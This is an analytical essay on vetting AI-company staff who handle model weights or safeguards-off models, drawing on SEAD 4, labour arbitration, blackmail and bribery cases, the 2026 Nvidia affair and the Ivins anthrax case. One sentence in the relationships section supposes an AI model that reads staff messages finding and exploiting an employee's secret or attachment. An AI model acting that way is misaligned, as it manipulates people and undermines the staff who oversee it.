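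Labour arbitrators, who settle disputes under union contracts, have developed a test for off-duty misconduct in general. Golick's *Discipline and discharge for off-duty misconduct* summarises a paper by Marvin Hill and Mark Kahn on what an employer can show: that the misconduct has damaged the business or is likely to if the employee returns, that colleagues may refuse to work with the employee or be in danger from them, or that the conduct is incompatible with the duties of the job. In *Drugs, Sex & Rock N' Roll*, practising arbitrators Scott and Diamond (2025) require objective evidence connecting the conduct to the employee's ability to do the job.

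The National Academy of Arbitrators' *Off Duty Misconduct in the Public Sector* rules out "mere speculation" about harm but allows arbitrators to presume harm from egregious conduct. Canadian arbitrators apply a similar test. Mondaq's *End of the Line* reports that an Alberta arbitrator upheld the dismissal of a transit operator who had sexually assaulted a co-worker off duty. Few AI researchers have a union contract, so the test is mainly useful to their employers as a model. Johns (2018) argues in *Toward a More Modern Application of the “Nexus to the Workplace” Test* that arbitrators need to re-examine the test because the workplace has changed.

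Arbitrators count damage to the employer's reputation toward showing a link, though the D.C. Circuit treated such damage with suspicion. The European Court of Human Rights' *Laurence Pay v the United Kingdom* (2008) shows that this reasoning can extend to lawful conduct outside work. Pay worked with sex offenders for the Lancashire Probation Service in England. He was also a director of a company that sold bondage equipment and performed in bondage shows at a private club. In July 2000 someone anonymously faxed the police about this, and an officer told the probation service. The service found photographs of his act on a linked website, suspended him on full pay and dismissed him in October. It accepted that he had not broken the criminal law.

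The court declared Pay's complaint inadmissible. It assumed, without deciding, that his right to respect for private life applied. It called dismissal a very severe measure for a specialist and acknowledged that the service might have tried something milder, because there was no evidence that many people knew about his activities. But it accepted that public knowledge of them could impair his work, and it gave weight to his refusal to accept that his employer's concern was reasonable or to change his connection with the company. One English appeal judge had observed that Pay was dismissed because of adverse publicity rather than unsuitability for the job.

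The English Court of Appeal had refused to apply the right at all because it found that Pay had forfeited his privacy. *Private life and dismissal*, a commentary on the case, argues that the European decision casts considerable doubt on how that court treated privacy in dismissal claims. This could matter to staff at Google DeepMind, because English employment tribunals also consider the right when a private employer dismisses someone.

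Harm to reputation is usually a poor reason for an exclusion. If embarrassing photographs of a weights custodian appear online, withdrawing the custodian's access would not undo the embarrassment. Reputation would be a better reason to exclude an evaluator who had placed large bets on a model's release date, because outsiders would have reason to doubt the test results for as long as that person produced them.

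### How SEAD 4 works

US security clearances follow a different approach, set out in SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence signed the directive on 10 December 2016, and it took effect the following June. It replaced guidelines from 2005 after eight years of review, according to ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released* (2017).

The 2017 text of SEAD 4 still appears to be current. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance*, an archived official list, records a 2020 revision to a neighbouring directive but none to SEAD 4. Jones also treats the 2017 text as in force in *The Whole-Person Concept*, a guide on a recruitment site. The guidelines apply to more than secrets, since the Department of Energy uses them to decide who may have access to special nuclear material.

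Each of the thirteen guidelines states a concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify someone and conditions that may mitigate the concern. For example, the guideline on outside activities addresses the concern that outside work may conflict with a person's security duties and make a leak more likely. One potentially disqualifying condition is any service, paid or unpaid, with a person or organisation that publishes on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. An AI researcher who helped a friend edit a newsletter on export controls would meet this condition even if no one had suggested what might leak. The concern weakens if the security office examines the activity and finds no conflict, or if the person stops when told about one.

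The adjudicator (the official who decides the case) then considers the whole person. ODNI lists nine factors for weighing conduct:

- its nature, extent and seriousness
- the circumstances, including whether the person took part knowingly
- how often and how recently it happened
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- how far participation was voluntary
- rehabilitation or other permanent change in behaviour
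- the motivation
- the potential for pressure, coercion or exploitation
- the likelihood that it will continue or recur

If the person already has access, the adjudicator also considers whether they reported the problem voluntarily, answered questions truthfully, sought help where appropriate and changed their behaviour.

Adjudicators weigh these factors using judgement rather than a score. One serious matter can justify a refusal, and so can several minor ones under different headings, even if none would be enough alone. Adjudicators can also approve access with a warning or, for someone who would otherwise fail, recommend approval with conditions such as extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements. Congress has removed a few matters from this judgement, including current illegal drug use, which bars a person outright. In every other case, access must be "clearly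 consistent with the interests of the United States", and adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

Most of the mitigating conditions in ODNI's guidelines concern whether a person still has a weakness, and the guidelines cover that question thoroughly. They require much less about how the person's role could turn the weakness into harm. None of the nine factors concerns what the job would let the person do. Each guideline explains why a type of conduct raises doubts about people in general, and an adjudicator can rely on that explanation without identifying anything this person might do. The guidelines also treat safeguards as secondary, on the principle that oversight cannot replace the integrity of the person with access, though an adjudicator can still attach conditions.

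The standard for security clearances requires less proof of a link than *Norton* did. NASA lost that case because it could not show a specific connection, but an applicant can be denied a clearance because the adjudicator still has doubts.

### The case for each standard

SEAD 4's caution makes sense where a single betrayal does permanent damage. Someone about to sell secrets has good reason to appear normal, so an employer that waits for a specific connection between conduct and role may find it only when investigating afterwards. Refusing access is also usually less severe than dismissal, so a lower threshold is easier to accept.

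Agencies also have an administrative reason to assess general trustworthiness. ODNI points out that they often cannot predict whether a person will later need access to the most restricted information. This reason hardly applies to an AI company, which can look up exactly what an employee's account can do.

Requiring a specific connection between conduct and role protects staff from vague suspicion. The D.C. Circuit doubted that many civil servants had never done anything that prevailing morals condemned. An employer that can act on any doubt will probably doubt people whose lives look unfamiliar, as NASA's custom of dismissing gay employees illustrates. When the employer states how the conduct could lead to harm, the employee can also respond to that claim. She can show, for example, that her account has no permission to export model weights, or that her husband already knows about the affair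 that might expose her to blackmail.

The specific story that *Norton*'s standard requires is easy to invent, and almost any secret can be made into a story about blackmail. The requirement only helps if somebody checks the story against the person's permissions and behaviour. It can also block a justified restriction when a company is right to worry about someone but can't foresee what they would do.

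An AI company can combine the two standards. It should always have to state the route to harm, because it set the permissions and can describe them without intelligence files. Whether someone still has a weakness is harder to establish, because it often depends on private facts the company cannot check. For the most dangerous access, it is reasonable to tolerate more doubt on that point, as ODNI does.

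### An invented example: a hidden gambling debt

Dana, an invented employee, owes $150,000 after three years of online sports betting. Her husband doesn't know. She left the box for large debts blank on the company's disclosure form. A later check reveals that one of her lenders won a court judgment against her.

Some of the evidence is the same whatever her job. The judgment proves one debt, but the company needs statements or an admission to establish the total. The blank box shows deliberate concealment only if she understood the question. Her need for money may grow every month if she is still betting, but she is under much less pressure if she has stopped and is repaying on schedule. Once her husband knows, nobody can threaten to tell him. If she earns $400,000 a year, she can probably repay the debt, so the company should worry less about the amount than about the secrecy and any continued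 betting.

An adjudicator using SEAD 4 could consider these facts under three guidelines. The financial guideline lists concealed gambling losses, the psychological conditions guideline lists pathological gambling, and the "Personal Conduct" guideline lists deliberate omissions from security forms. The file could therefore appear to contain three separate problems, although it records only one debt and one box left blank on a form.

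Suppose Dana is a product engineer who builds the company's billing pages and has no access to model weights or models with safeguards turned off. Her debt gives her a motive to steal, but it doesn't justify barring her from those systems, because she already has no way to reach or misuse them. The company might reasonably check whether she could divert customer payments, and requiring a second approval for refunds would remove most of that risk.

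*Norton* would not help the company much either. The court said debt had justified some government dismissals partly because creditors could not seize federal wages and pestered the agencies instead, a problem private employers don't have. Under SEAD 4, by contrast, an adjudicator could refuse her a clearance on the same facts, because none of the nine factors concerns her job. The company should reconsider if she applies to the team that guards the weights, or if it discovers that product engineers have more access than their job descriptions suggest.

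Now suppose Dana is an evaluator who tests whether a model with its safeguards off can help someone build a biological weapon. A buyer could pay her to put his questions to the model or to hand over answers she has already collected. This is a specific route to harm, but it requires a buyer who wants that information and knows she can get it.

Safeguards would stop some of this. If the model runs on an isolated machine and a colleague reads the prompt logs every day, an unexplained series of questions should stand out. But the answers from her approved tests would look normal in the logs, and she could photograph them on the screen. The company could therefore withdraw her permission to use the model alone but let her continue testing with a second tester and no phone in the room. This resembles the conditional access that ODNI allows and would harm her much less than losing the work altogether.

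**A weights custodian.** The case is strongest if Dana can move raw weights. A foreign intelligence service could easily pay off her debt many times over, and she would only have to act once. If she can complete an export alone, no safeguard would stop her, and the company should withdraw that permission as soon as it confirms that she has the debt and is still under pressure from it. It could suspend the permission while it investigates. The link between her debt and her role would probably also satisfy the court in *Norton*, because it is specific and the harm is reasonably foreseeable.

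If every export needs a second person's approval, the company should find out how the control works in practice, because a colleague who has approved Dana's requests for two years may no longer look at what she is sending. If he does examine each transfer and she cannot overrule him, she could perhaps stay in the role under closer monitoring. Otherwise, she should lose the right to start exports but could keep custodial tasks that do not involve moving the weights. Telling her husband, giving up betting and repaying the lenders would remove most of the reasons for the restriction, but the company would still have to decide how to treat the blank box.

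## Conduct that others can exploit: secrets, debts and relationships

Dana's gambling debt matters partly because someone else could exploit it. Many private facts worry a security team for the same reason. An intelligence officer with photographs of an engineer's affair might press her to copy model weights, even though the affair doesn't make her careless with them. She may have broken no law and wish nobody harm. Her employer is worried about what someone else might do, so it needs evidence about that possibility as well as about her.

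### The blackmail argument

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The person has a secret.
2. Exposure would cost them dearly.
3. A hostile party can learn the secret.
4. The person would betray the role rather than accept exposure.

A background check usually provides evidence for only the first premise. The second depends on who already knows and how they would react, which the company can often find out by asking. The third is plausible for anything an ordinary investigator could discover, since a foreign intelligence service has more time and fewer scruples.

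The fourth premise is the weakest. Someone who gives in to a blackmailer commits a serious crime, and the blackmailer still has the photographs and now also knows about the theft, which is a much worse secret. A person who thought this through would usually refuse. But frightened people don't always think things through, and a skilled blackmailer may begin by asking for something trivial, such as an internal phone list.

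SEAD 4's guideline on sexual behaviour lists as concerns behaviour that leaves a person open to coercion, criminal acts, compulsive or high-risk behaviour that the person cannot stop, and behaviour that is public or shows poor judgement. The concern weakens if nobody could any longer use the behaviour for coercion, or if it is "strictly private, consensual, and discreet". The last condition is awkward because a blackmailer can threaten to reveal what a person has kept private. An adjudicator therefore has to ask whom the person would be afraid to tell. A man who hides an affair would fear his wife finding out, but a couple who keep their sex life to themselves may have nobody to fear.

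Soviet intelligence tried to blackmail two men in Moscow in the 1950s over sex with other men. John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy, was photographed and passed naval secrets to the Soviets until his arrest in 1962. Joseph Alsop, an American newspaper columnist, refused in 1957 and reported the approach to US officials. Two cases prove little, and Vassall also took Soviet money. But the men's circumstances may have mattered. If exposed, Vassall would have lost his post and risked prison, because sex between men was still a crime in Britain, whereas Alsop did not depend on a government for his job.

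### Gay staff and Executive Order 10450

The US government applied the blackmail argument to gay employees on a large scale. Executive Order 10450, which President Eisenhower signed in April 1953, listed "sexual perversion" among the facts that could make someone a security risk. Officials understood this to include homosexuality, and agencies forced out thousands of people. The order listed vulnerability to coercion separately, so an agency could exclude a gay employee without showing that anyone could coerce them.

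A Senate subcommittee set out the reasoning in 1950. Its main example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer who betrayed secrets to Russia before the First World War. Many historians now think that Redl's main motive was money. The subcommittee identified no American whom blackmailers had forced to betray secrets.

The policy also created part of the danger it was meant to prevent. Exposure would harm a gay civil servant largely because the government would dismiss them and might tell later employers why. If a Soviet officer threatened an employee, the employee could not report the threat without admitting to grounds for dismissal. By making exposure more harmful and reporting more dangerous, the government strengthened the second and fourth premises of its argument.

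The first premise did not hold for employees who were open about their sexuality. Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the Army Map Service had dismissed in 1957, argued for years on behalf of people seeking clearances that someone who was openly gay had nothing left to expose. Agencies that excluded such people anyway must have had some other objection.

Later research gave the policy little support. Theodore Sarbin and Kenneth Karols reviewed the evidence for a Defense Department research centre in *Nonconforming Sexual Orientations and Military Suitability* (1988) and concluded that sexual orientation was unrelated to job performance. The psychologist Gregory Herek examined the security arguments in *Gay People and Government Security Clearances* (1990) and found no basis in the research for treating gay people as a group as more prone to psychological disorder, more open to blackmail or less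 trustworthy.

In a 1991 report for the same centre, Sarbin counted 117 Americans who had committed or attempted espionage since 1945. Only six had been identified as gay. None of the six appeared to have been a target of blackmail, though one claimed to have been coerced. Their motives resembled those of the other spies, chiefly money and then resentment. The Defense Department's later espionage studies also record coercion as a motive in only a small share of cases.

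These counts omit spies who were never caught, and a government that excluded gay people would expect to find few of them among its spies. The Vassall case shows that such blackmail could work. But many gay people hid their sexuality while serving throughout the period, which put them under the pressure that worried officials. If blackmail had been an easy way to recruit them, Sarbin should have found some clear examples.

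In *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office* (1990), a federal appeals court nevertheless allowed the Defense Department to investigate gay applicants more intensively than others. The court relied on evidence that hostile intelligence services targeted gay people. That evidence supports the third premise, but an attempt to recruit someone does little to show whether they would agree.

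The US government dropped the policy in stages. The Civil Service Commission stopped treating homosexuality as a bar to most federal jobs in 1975. In 1995 President Clinton banned agencies from denying clearances because of sexual orientation. President Obama formally revoked the 1953 order in January 2017.

Britain kept its ban on gay people in the armed forces until the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it in *Smith and Grady v. United Kingdom* (1999). Jeanette Smith was a nurse in the Royal Air Force, and Graeme Grady was a sergeant who had worked for a British defence intelligence office in Washington. Both admitted they were gay, but investigators still questioned them about their sex lives, and the air force discharged them. The government defended the ban mainly on grounds of morale and fighting effectiveness rather than the risk of blackmail.

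The court held that both the investigations and the discharges violated the right to respect for private life. The government said it had continued the questioning partly to catch people who pretended to be gay to leave, but both applicants plainly wanted to stay. The court also rejected colleagues' hostility as a sufficient reason for the ban, comparing it to racial hostility. Britain lifted the ban in January 2000.

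### What disclosure can and cannot do

An employer can often remove a blackmailer's leverage by making it safe for staff to disclose secrets. If an evaluator tells the security team about an affair and keeps her access, a blackmailer can't pressure her by threatening to tell the company. She can also report a blackmail attempt right away, which may help the company protect her colleagues from the same person.

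Disclosure only works if employees believe they won't lose their access because of it. One well-known case in which a disclosure ended someone's career would probably deter everyone else from disclosing. An AI company could promise in advance not to exclude anyone merely for lawful private conduct they have disclosed, and that the security team will not pass the information to their managers. Most American staff can be dismissed without cause, so the company should put this promise into a contract or a binding policy.

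However, some secrets can still be used to pressure an employee after the company knows them. An employee who tells the security team about an affair may still fear her husband finding out. One who admits to tax fraud may still face prosecution, and one whose family would reject or attack him for being gay still has good reason to fear exposure. A threat against a relative abroad may not involve a secret. In these cases, the company should consider how much pressure remains and what the employee's access would let them do if they gave in to it. A temporary restriction like the ones suggested for Dana may be enough while the employee sorts out the problem.

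Disclosure also creates records that others can steal. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including details from clearance forms. An AI company that collected a "Private SF-86" from every employee would create a similar but smaller target. It can reduce the risk by asking only about matters that could affect a particular kind of access, and by recording that a concern has been resolved without keeping the intimate details.

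### Debt and bribery

The argument that debt makes staff exploitable assumes that the person needs more money than they can get lawfully, that someone would pay for what their access can provide, that the two can find each other, and that the person would accept. It doesn't require a secret or a threat, and the debtor can take the first step. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with debts and an expensive divorce, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered secrets for $50,000.

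Telling the employer about a debt helps less than telling them about a secret, because the person still owes the money. But the company can offer debt counselling, a salary advance or a loan on reasonable terms. This could cost far less than replacing a specialist, and it reduces the financial motive that others could exploit.

SEAD 4's financial guideline covers unpaid debts, persistent overspending, tax failures and borrowing to gamble. Its rationale is that financially overextended people are at greater risk of turning to illegal or questionable ways to raise money. Financial problems count less against a person if the causes were largely beyond their control, such as redundancy, divorce, a medical emergency or identity theft, and they then acted responsibly. Good-faith repayment and counselling that has brought the problem under control also count in the person's favour. A custodian who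 borrowed heavily for a child's operation and pays every month is therefore in a much better position than one who owes the same amount and ignores the lenders.

The guideline also covers unexplained wealth, which may be a sign that someone has already paid the person. This is harder to apply at an AI company, where an engineer may become a millionaire by selling shares, so a new house proves very little. High pay probably makes bribes less tempting for many staff, but people also take bribes for reasons other than debt, and a company that watches only employees in debt will miss wealthy ones who want more money.

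### Relationships used for recruitment

A relationship can give an outsider influence over an employee that threats or payment would not. It leads to harm only if the outsider works for a hostile party or comes under its control, the employee becomes attached, and the attachment either leads the employee to betray their employer or creates an opportunity to steal. Such an opportunity can arise even if the employee is loyal.

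The case of Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine guard at the embassy in Moscow, shows how a relationship can expose someone to persuasion. He began a relationship with a Soviet woman who worked there, and she introduced him to a KGB officer she called her uncle. Lonetree passed the officer information about the embassy before confessing to American officials in 1986. The Marines prohibited guards from having relationships with Soviet women, so he could not seek help without admitting he had broken the rules. A strict ban can deter some relationships, but it can also lead people to conceal the others.

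In a later American case, the relationship allegedly provided only an opportunity to obtain secrets. James Smith, an FBI agent, had a long affair with Katrina Leung, an informant he supervised. Prosecutors alleged that she secretly copied classified papers from his briefcase during his visits. A judge dismissed the charges against her for prosecutorial misconduct, and she later pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI and to a tax offence. If the allegation was true, a rule against taking the papers to her home would have prevented the loss, regardless of Smith's feelings for her.

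Under SEAD 4's guideline on foreign influence, an adjudicator considers whether a foreign contact's country is known to target Americans for sensitive information, and whether the person under review may one day have to choose between the contact and the United States. Sharing a home with someone of any citizenship can raise a concern if the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure. Casual and infrequent contact is less of a concern. An AI company could apply most of these criteria, but it would have trouble finding out whether an employee's partner works for an intelligence service.

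Companies have begun to hire people who know how such approaches work. In The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a former CIA officer who now advises executives describes teaching them to recognise spies who stage chance encounters at gyms and coffee shops. This training has an advantage over exclusion because it also helps employees with no troubling history.

An AI model with access to staff messages might also find and exploit a secret, or take advantage of an employee's attachment to the model. Two-person control over the model's safeguards helps against this risk too.

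### The Nvidia case

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry, resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports of affairs. One reported affair was with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. Another was with an Nvidia executive who reported to him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump lobbied for his return.

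A secret affair or an undisclosed debt can give an outsider leverage over someone with access to a safety-critical AI system. US security clearance rules offer a model for judging that risk. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) treat concealed personal conduct as a concern when it leaves a person vulnerable to exploitation, manipulation or duress, and they count steps to reduce that vulnerability in the person's favor. An AI developer using the same test would ask whether the conduct gives someone leverage over the employee, and whether disclosure or repayment would remove it, before barring them.

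US officials have accused Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Reuters could not reach her for comment. The Justice Department has not publicly concluded that she was a spy, according to IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026). Megaspeed, which US authorities are investigating over the suspected diversion of chips to China, denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang told House committees that he did not believe she was a spy or that he had ever given her sensitive information. He also said the government had never given him a "defensive briefing" about her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

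The case fits the blackmail argument only in part. He had a secret, and he lost his job for a time when it was exposed. If Alice Huang did work with an intelligence service, that service could have learned the secret from her. But none of these reports describes a threat to expose him or anything he did to prevent exposure. Once the affair was public, nobody could blackmail him with it.

The concern about access has more support. Alice Huang had unsupervised access to his phone and laptop in China at least once, according to a House committee statement cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s new revelations on affairs expose security blindspot* (2026). The devices held sensitive business information. He told lawmakers that he had no reason to believe anyone had taken anything, but a skilled intruder might leave no trace that he would notice. Examining the devices would provide better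 evidence than his impression. For future trips, a company could issue laptops that hold almost no data.

She also asked him for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China, according to a congressman's account of testimony by the company's general counsel. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports the account and adds that Nvidia declined to comment. An intelligence service might want someone in that post, but an ambitious executive with experience in the industry might also want the job, so the request alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

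Jensen Huang had also held a US security clearance, so he may have had to report the relationship. The Department of Energy gave him a "Q" clearance, which covers nuclear secrets, in 2019, according to CNN sources cited in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang’s security clearance that helped him access US’s nuclear secrets, revoked* (2026). He testified that others had filled out his forms and that his lawyers had since told him he did not have to disclose Alice Huang. Former officials disagreed, including David Laufman, who once led the Justice Department's counterintelligence section. Laufman told Bloomberg that Jensen Huang had to disclose the relationship while it continued.

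The status of the clearance is also unclear. ABC Color's *Huang pudo acceder a secretos nucleares de Estados Unidos, según CNN* (2026), which relays the same CNN report in Spanish, attributes the claim of a recent revocation to a single source and says the reason is unknown. It is therefore too early to treat the reported revocation as an official finding about the affair. One lawmaker said Huang knew essentially nothing about the clearance or its reporting requirements. Whatever the legal answer, a reporting rule gives little protection if the person it covers doesn't know about it and leaves the form to assistants.

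NVIDIA's board reinstated Jensen Huang while its own committee was still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. The company had hired an outside law firm for the investigation. The board said it was confident that his return posed "no national security risk", but a governance scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia board’s Jensen Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say* objected that it had decided before it had the evidence. According to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, Trump cited an assurance from the attorney general that officials had no evidence Huang had acted illegally. But someone else could have copied Huang's files even if he had broken no law.

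At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang, "Your moral failings are your own," but added that national security was a matter for the committee (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The affair with the Nvidia subordinate raises questions about power and conflicts of interest at work, but it doesn't by itself suggest that a foreign state had gained any influence.

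An AI company facing similar facts about someone who handles weights could choose measures short of removal or full reinstatement. It could suspend that person's right to export weights, examine their devices and keep them out of decisions about the partner's employer until the investigation ended. This would be harder with a chief executive, who can overrule whoever imposes the limits. Nvidia has since announced a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence, who will both report to Huang.

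## Conduct that shows how a person behaves: dishonesty, violence and intoxication

A security team may also worry about someone whom no outsider is trying to influence. If an evaluator lied to a bank to get a mortgage, her employer may wonder whether she would also lie about a test result. The employer is treating the lie as evidence of how she behaves in general. This inference from character can fail because people often behave differently in different settings.

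### From one act to a habit

Lying on a mortgage application and falsifying a test result have little in common apart from the lie. The evaluator lied to the bank to get a house, on a form she expected nobody to check. If she falsified a test, she would be deceiving colleagues she sees every day, perhaps for no reward, about a model that might help someone build a weapon. Plenty of people who would exaggerate their income to a bank would never consider falsifying a test like that.

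In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May reported giving thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in class, at home and in games. A child's behaviour in one setting only weakly predicted the same child's behaviour in another. Later psychologists found that people look much more consistent when researchers average their behaviour over many occasions. Schoolchildren differ greatly from staff who guard model weights, but the results suggest that a company should rely little on a single act and more on a pattern across several settings.

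It should also compare the private situation with the job. Private conduct is a better guide to conduct at work if the temptation was similar, the person was just as unlikely to be caught, and they knew that others were relying on them. Behaviour on the job is usually better evidence than private conduct. For example, ten years of test reports that were checked and found accurate are a good reason to trust the next one.

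### Dishonesty, above all in vetting

ODNI covers dishonesty mainly in its "Personal Conduct" guideline. Its concern is that someone who is dishonest or lacks candour may be unreliable and fail to protect sensitive information. People who refuse to answer lawful questions fully and truthfully, or to cooperate with the clearance process at all, will normally be denied clearance.

Dishonesty may be less concerning if the person corrected the lie promptly and in good faith before anyone confronted them. The same applies if they left something out on the advice of a lawyer or security adviser, then cooperated fully once they learned of the requirement. An old or minor lie also counts for less if the person is unlikely to lie again.

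Personal conduct is the second most frequent cause of clearance denials and revocations, according to ClearanceJobs, which attributes most of the cases to deliberate falsehoods on the government's questionnaire. *Personal Conduct*, a page by the clearance consultancy FEDCAS, reports that about 30 per cent of the cases before the Defense Department's hearing judges involve the personal conduct guideline. These figures reflect how heavily agencies rely on candour, but they are not evidence that people who lie on forms go on to leak secrets.

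A lie often matters more than the fact it hides. Suppose an engineer of 35 has a drug conviction from when he was 20. If he discloses it, the fifteen years since then count strongly in his favour, but if he hides it, he commits new misconduct that the passage of time can't excuse. The lie also largely avoids the problem that conduct in one setting may not predict conduct in another, because he told it to the company considering whether to trust him, about a security matter, knowing the company would rely on his answer. It also casts doubt on his other answers, many of which the company can't check.

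Still, people lie on these forms for reasons that have little to do with how they would treat model weights. They may be ashamed, or believe, perhaps correctly, that an honest answer would keep them from being hired. If a company excludes people for admitting minor misconduct, applicants will learn to hide it. A company should also give little weight to a false answer if it had no right to ask the question, as when a California employer asks an applicant about past cannabis use.

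The box Dana left blank on her disclosure form is harder to judge. Her company found the debt through its own check, so she can no longer correct the omission before being confronted. If she left it blank deliberately, the company will still have a reason to restrict her after she has repaid the lenders.

Dishonesty matters most for evaluators, because a company often can't repeat their tests and has to trust their reports. It matters less for a custodian whose every action appears in a log that someone else controls.

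### Disregard for rules

Several ODNI guidelines cover people who ignore rules. "Personal Conduct" includes a pattern of rule violations, and the guideline on criminal conduct includes a series of minor offences that would not matter individually. Separate guidelines cover the handling of protected information, including a former employer's trade secrets, and the misuse of information technology. The common concern is that the person will not follow security rules either.

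The conduct counts for less if it is old, if poor training caused it, or if it was accidental and the person reported it promptly. For security lapses, responding well to retraining also counts in the person's favor.

Much ordinary rule-breaking is poor evidence about security. A researcher with many speeding tickets may be careful with passwords. Breaking into a neighbour's network as an adult is closer to the conduct a company fears, and ODNI's guideline covers unauthorised entry into any computer system, whoever owns it. But some good computer security practitioners started by breaking into things as teenagers. The company should ask whether they now stay within the permissions they are given.

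ODNI treats misuse of technology as less serious if it was minor and done solely for efficiency. This mitigating condition would be a bad fit for an AI company. An engineer who copies a model to an unapproved machine to finish an experiment on time would be acting for efficiency, but the copy would be just as easy to steal whatever the motive. People who manage the isolated networks where weights are stored need to tolerate tedious procedures, so a habit of taking shortcuts is more relevant to their job than to most others.

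### Violence and threats

ODNI has no separate guideline for violence and covers it under several others. Assault and stalking are criminal conduct, and sexual assault also falls under sexual behaviour, whether or not anyone has prosecuted it. The "Personal Conduct" guideline includes violent behaviour generally, the alcohol guideline includes drink-related abuse of a spouse or child, and the psychological conditions guideline includes violent behaviour that may indicate a disorder. The stated concern is nearly always the person's judgement, reliability and willingness to obey the law.

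As with other crimes, the concern weakens with time and rehabilitation, or if the behaviour happened in unusual circumstances that are unlikely to recur. It may also be weaker if the person has acknowledged the behaviour and obtained counselling. The concern does not apply if there is no reliable evidence that the person behaved this way.

Domestic violence and stalking are too different to support one conclusion. Domestic violence is the clearest example of behavior that may not carry over to work, since some men who beat their partners are calm and careful on the job. It does show that a man will hurt someone who has little power to stop him, but copying a file without permission is a quite different act. Stalking is more relevant to the job because it often involves patiently and secretly collecting information about a person. A stalker should not be able to read users' private conversations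 with a model, or to ask a model without safeguards how to get into an ex-partner's phone.

Threats against a group or the public are the most relevant to work with safeguards-off models, because such a model could help carry them out. Colleagues don't always report these threats. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009 after years of defending suicide bombers to colleagues and superiors. Removing an officer was slow and burdensome, and Hasan was about to transfer to another base. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. Their fear was understandable, and a rule that addressed threats and support for violence, whatever the speaker's religion, would have made it easier to act.

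Sexual assault and other violence also bear on colleagues' safety. The draft SL5 standard would put two people together in closed, guarded areas, and a company should think hard before asking anyone to work there alone with someone who has assaulted a co-worker. The risk to colleagues is a good reason to keep that person out of those areas, even if nobody thinks they would steal anything.

### Drink and drugs

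Alcohol is a concern because it can lead to poor judgement and loss of control over impulses. ODNI lists drink-driving, fights, turning up to work drunk, and drinking to the point of impaired judgement, whether or not the person has been diagnosed with an alcohol use disorder. Drug use is a concern because it may impair the person and because illegal use shows an unwillingness to follow laws and rules. ODNI lists illegal drug use while holding a clearance separately.

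Someone with a drinking problem can offset the concern by acknowledging it and showing an established pattern of abstinence or reduced drinking, in line with medical advice. Someone who has used drugs can show that they have stopped, avoided the people and places involved, and signed a statement accepting that any further use is grounds for losing access. Treatment can also count in a person's favor, and the law protects some people in treatment.

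An AI company has more reason to worry about staff being impaired than about their breaking drug laws. An engineer who takes MDMA at a festival once a year breaks the law, but so do many people who are careful with their employer's property. If she signed an agreement to stop and then broke it, that would be better evidence about whether she can be trusted with the company's systems, because she broke a promise about her access to them.

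Impairment matters most in jobs where someone has to act quickly and alone. An engineer on call at night may have to approve an urgent transfer of weights or shut down a model that is attacking another network. By contrast, an evaluator who writes a report over several weeks, with colleagues reading drafts, has time to correct a bad day's work. The company could check that whoever is on call is fit to work, which is more direct than asking about their drinking off duty. Heavy drinkers may also talk too freely, but so do some sober people, so a company should look for signs that a particular employee has done it.

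### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) named Ivins as the sole attacker. He had taken a fatal overdose in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

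A federal judge then authorised a nine-member Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel to study Ivins's psychiatric records and draw lessons for preventing future attacks. In March 2011, the panel reported that he had a long history of mental illness when he joined the laboratory in 1980 and that, had officials known, this would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance and therefore from access to anthrax, according to CBS News' *Panel*.

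The panel described conduct as well as illness. *Lessons not learned* (Culp, 2013) quotes the panel's finding that Ivins "had committed repeated acts of breaking and entering as well as burglary" over the twenty years before the attacks. Nobody had caught him, and he had told only his psychiatrists. He held a grudge against a student sorority, Kappa Kappa Gamma, because a member had rejected him at college. *Risky Business* (Gustavson) reports from a talk by the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten that Ivins several times made round trips of more than 500 miles to take insignia from the sorority's houses.

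Ivins's burglaries are by far the most relevant to his job. A man who repeatedly plans secret entries into locked buildings, takes what he wants and goes back to work as usual has shown several of the abilities and habits that an inside thief needs. Other facts in his file are almost irrelevant to the job. He told FBI agents in 2007 that he did things that would "not be acceptable to most people", including cross-dressing, according to interview records published by PBS. Cross-dressing harms nobody and has no bearing on how a man handles anthrax, though hiding it could in theory have exposed him to blackmail.

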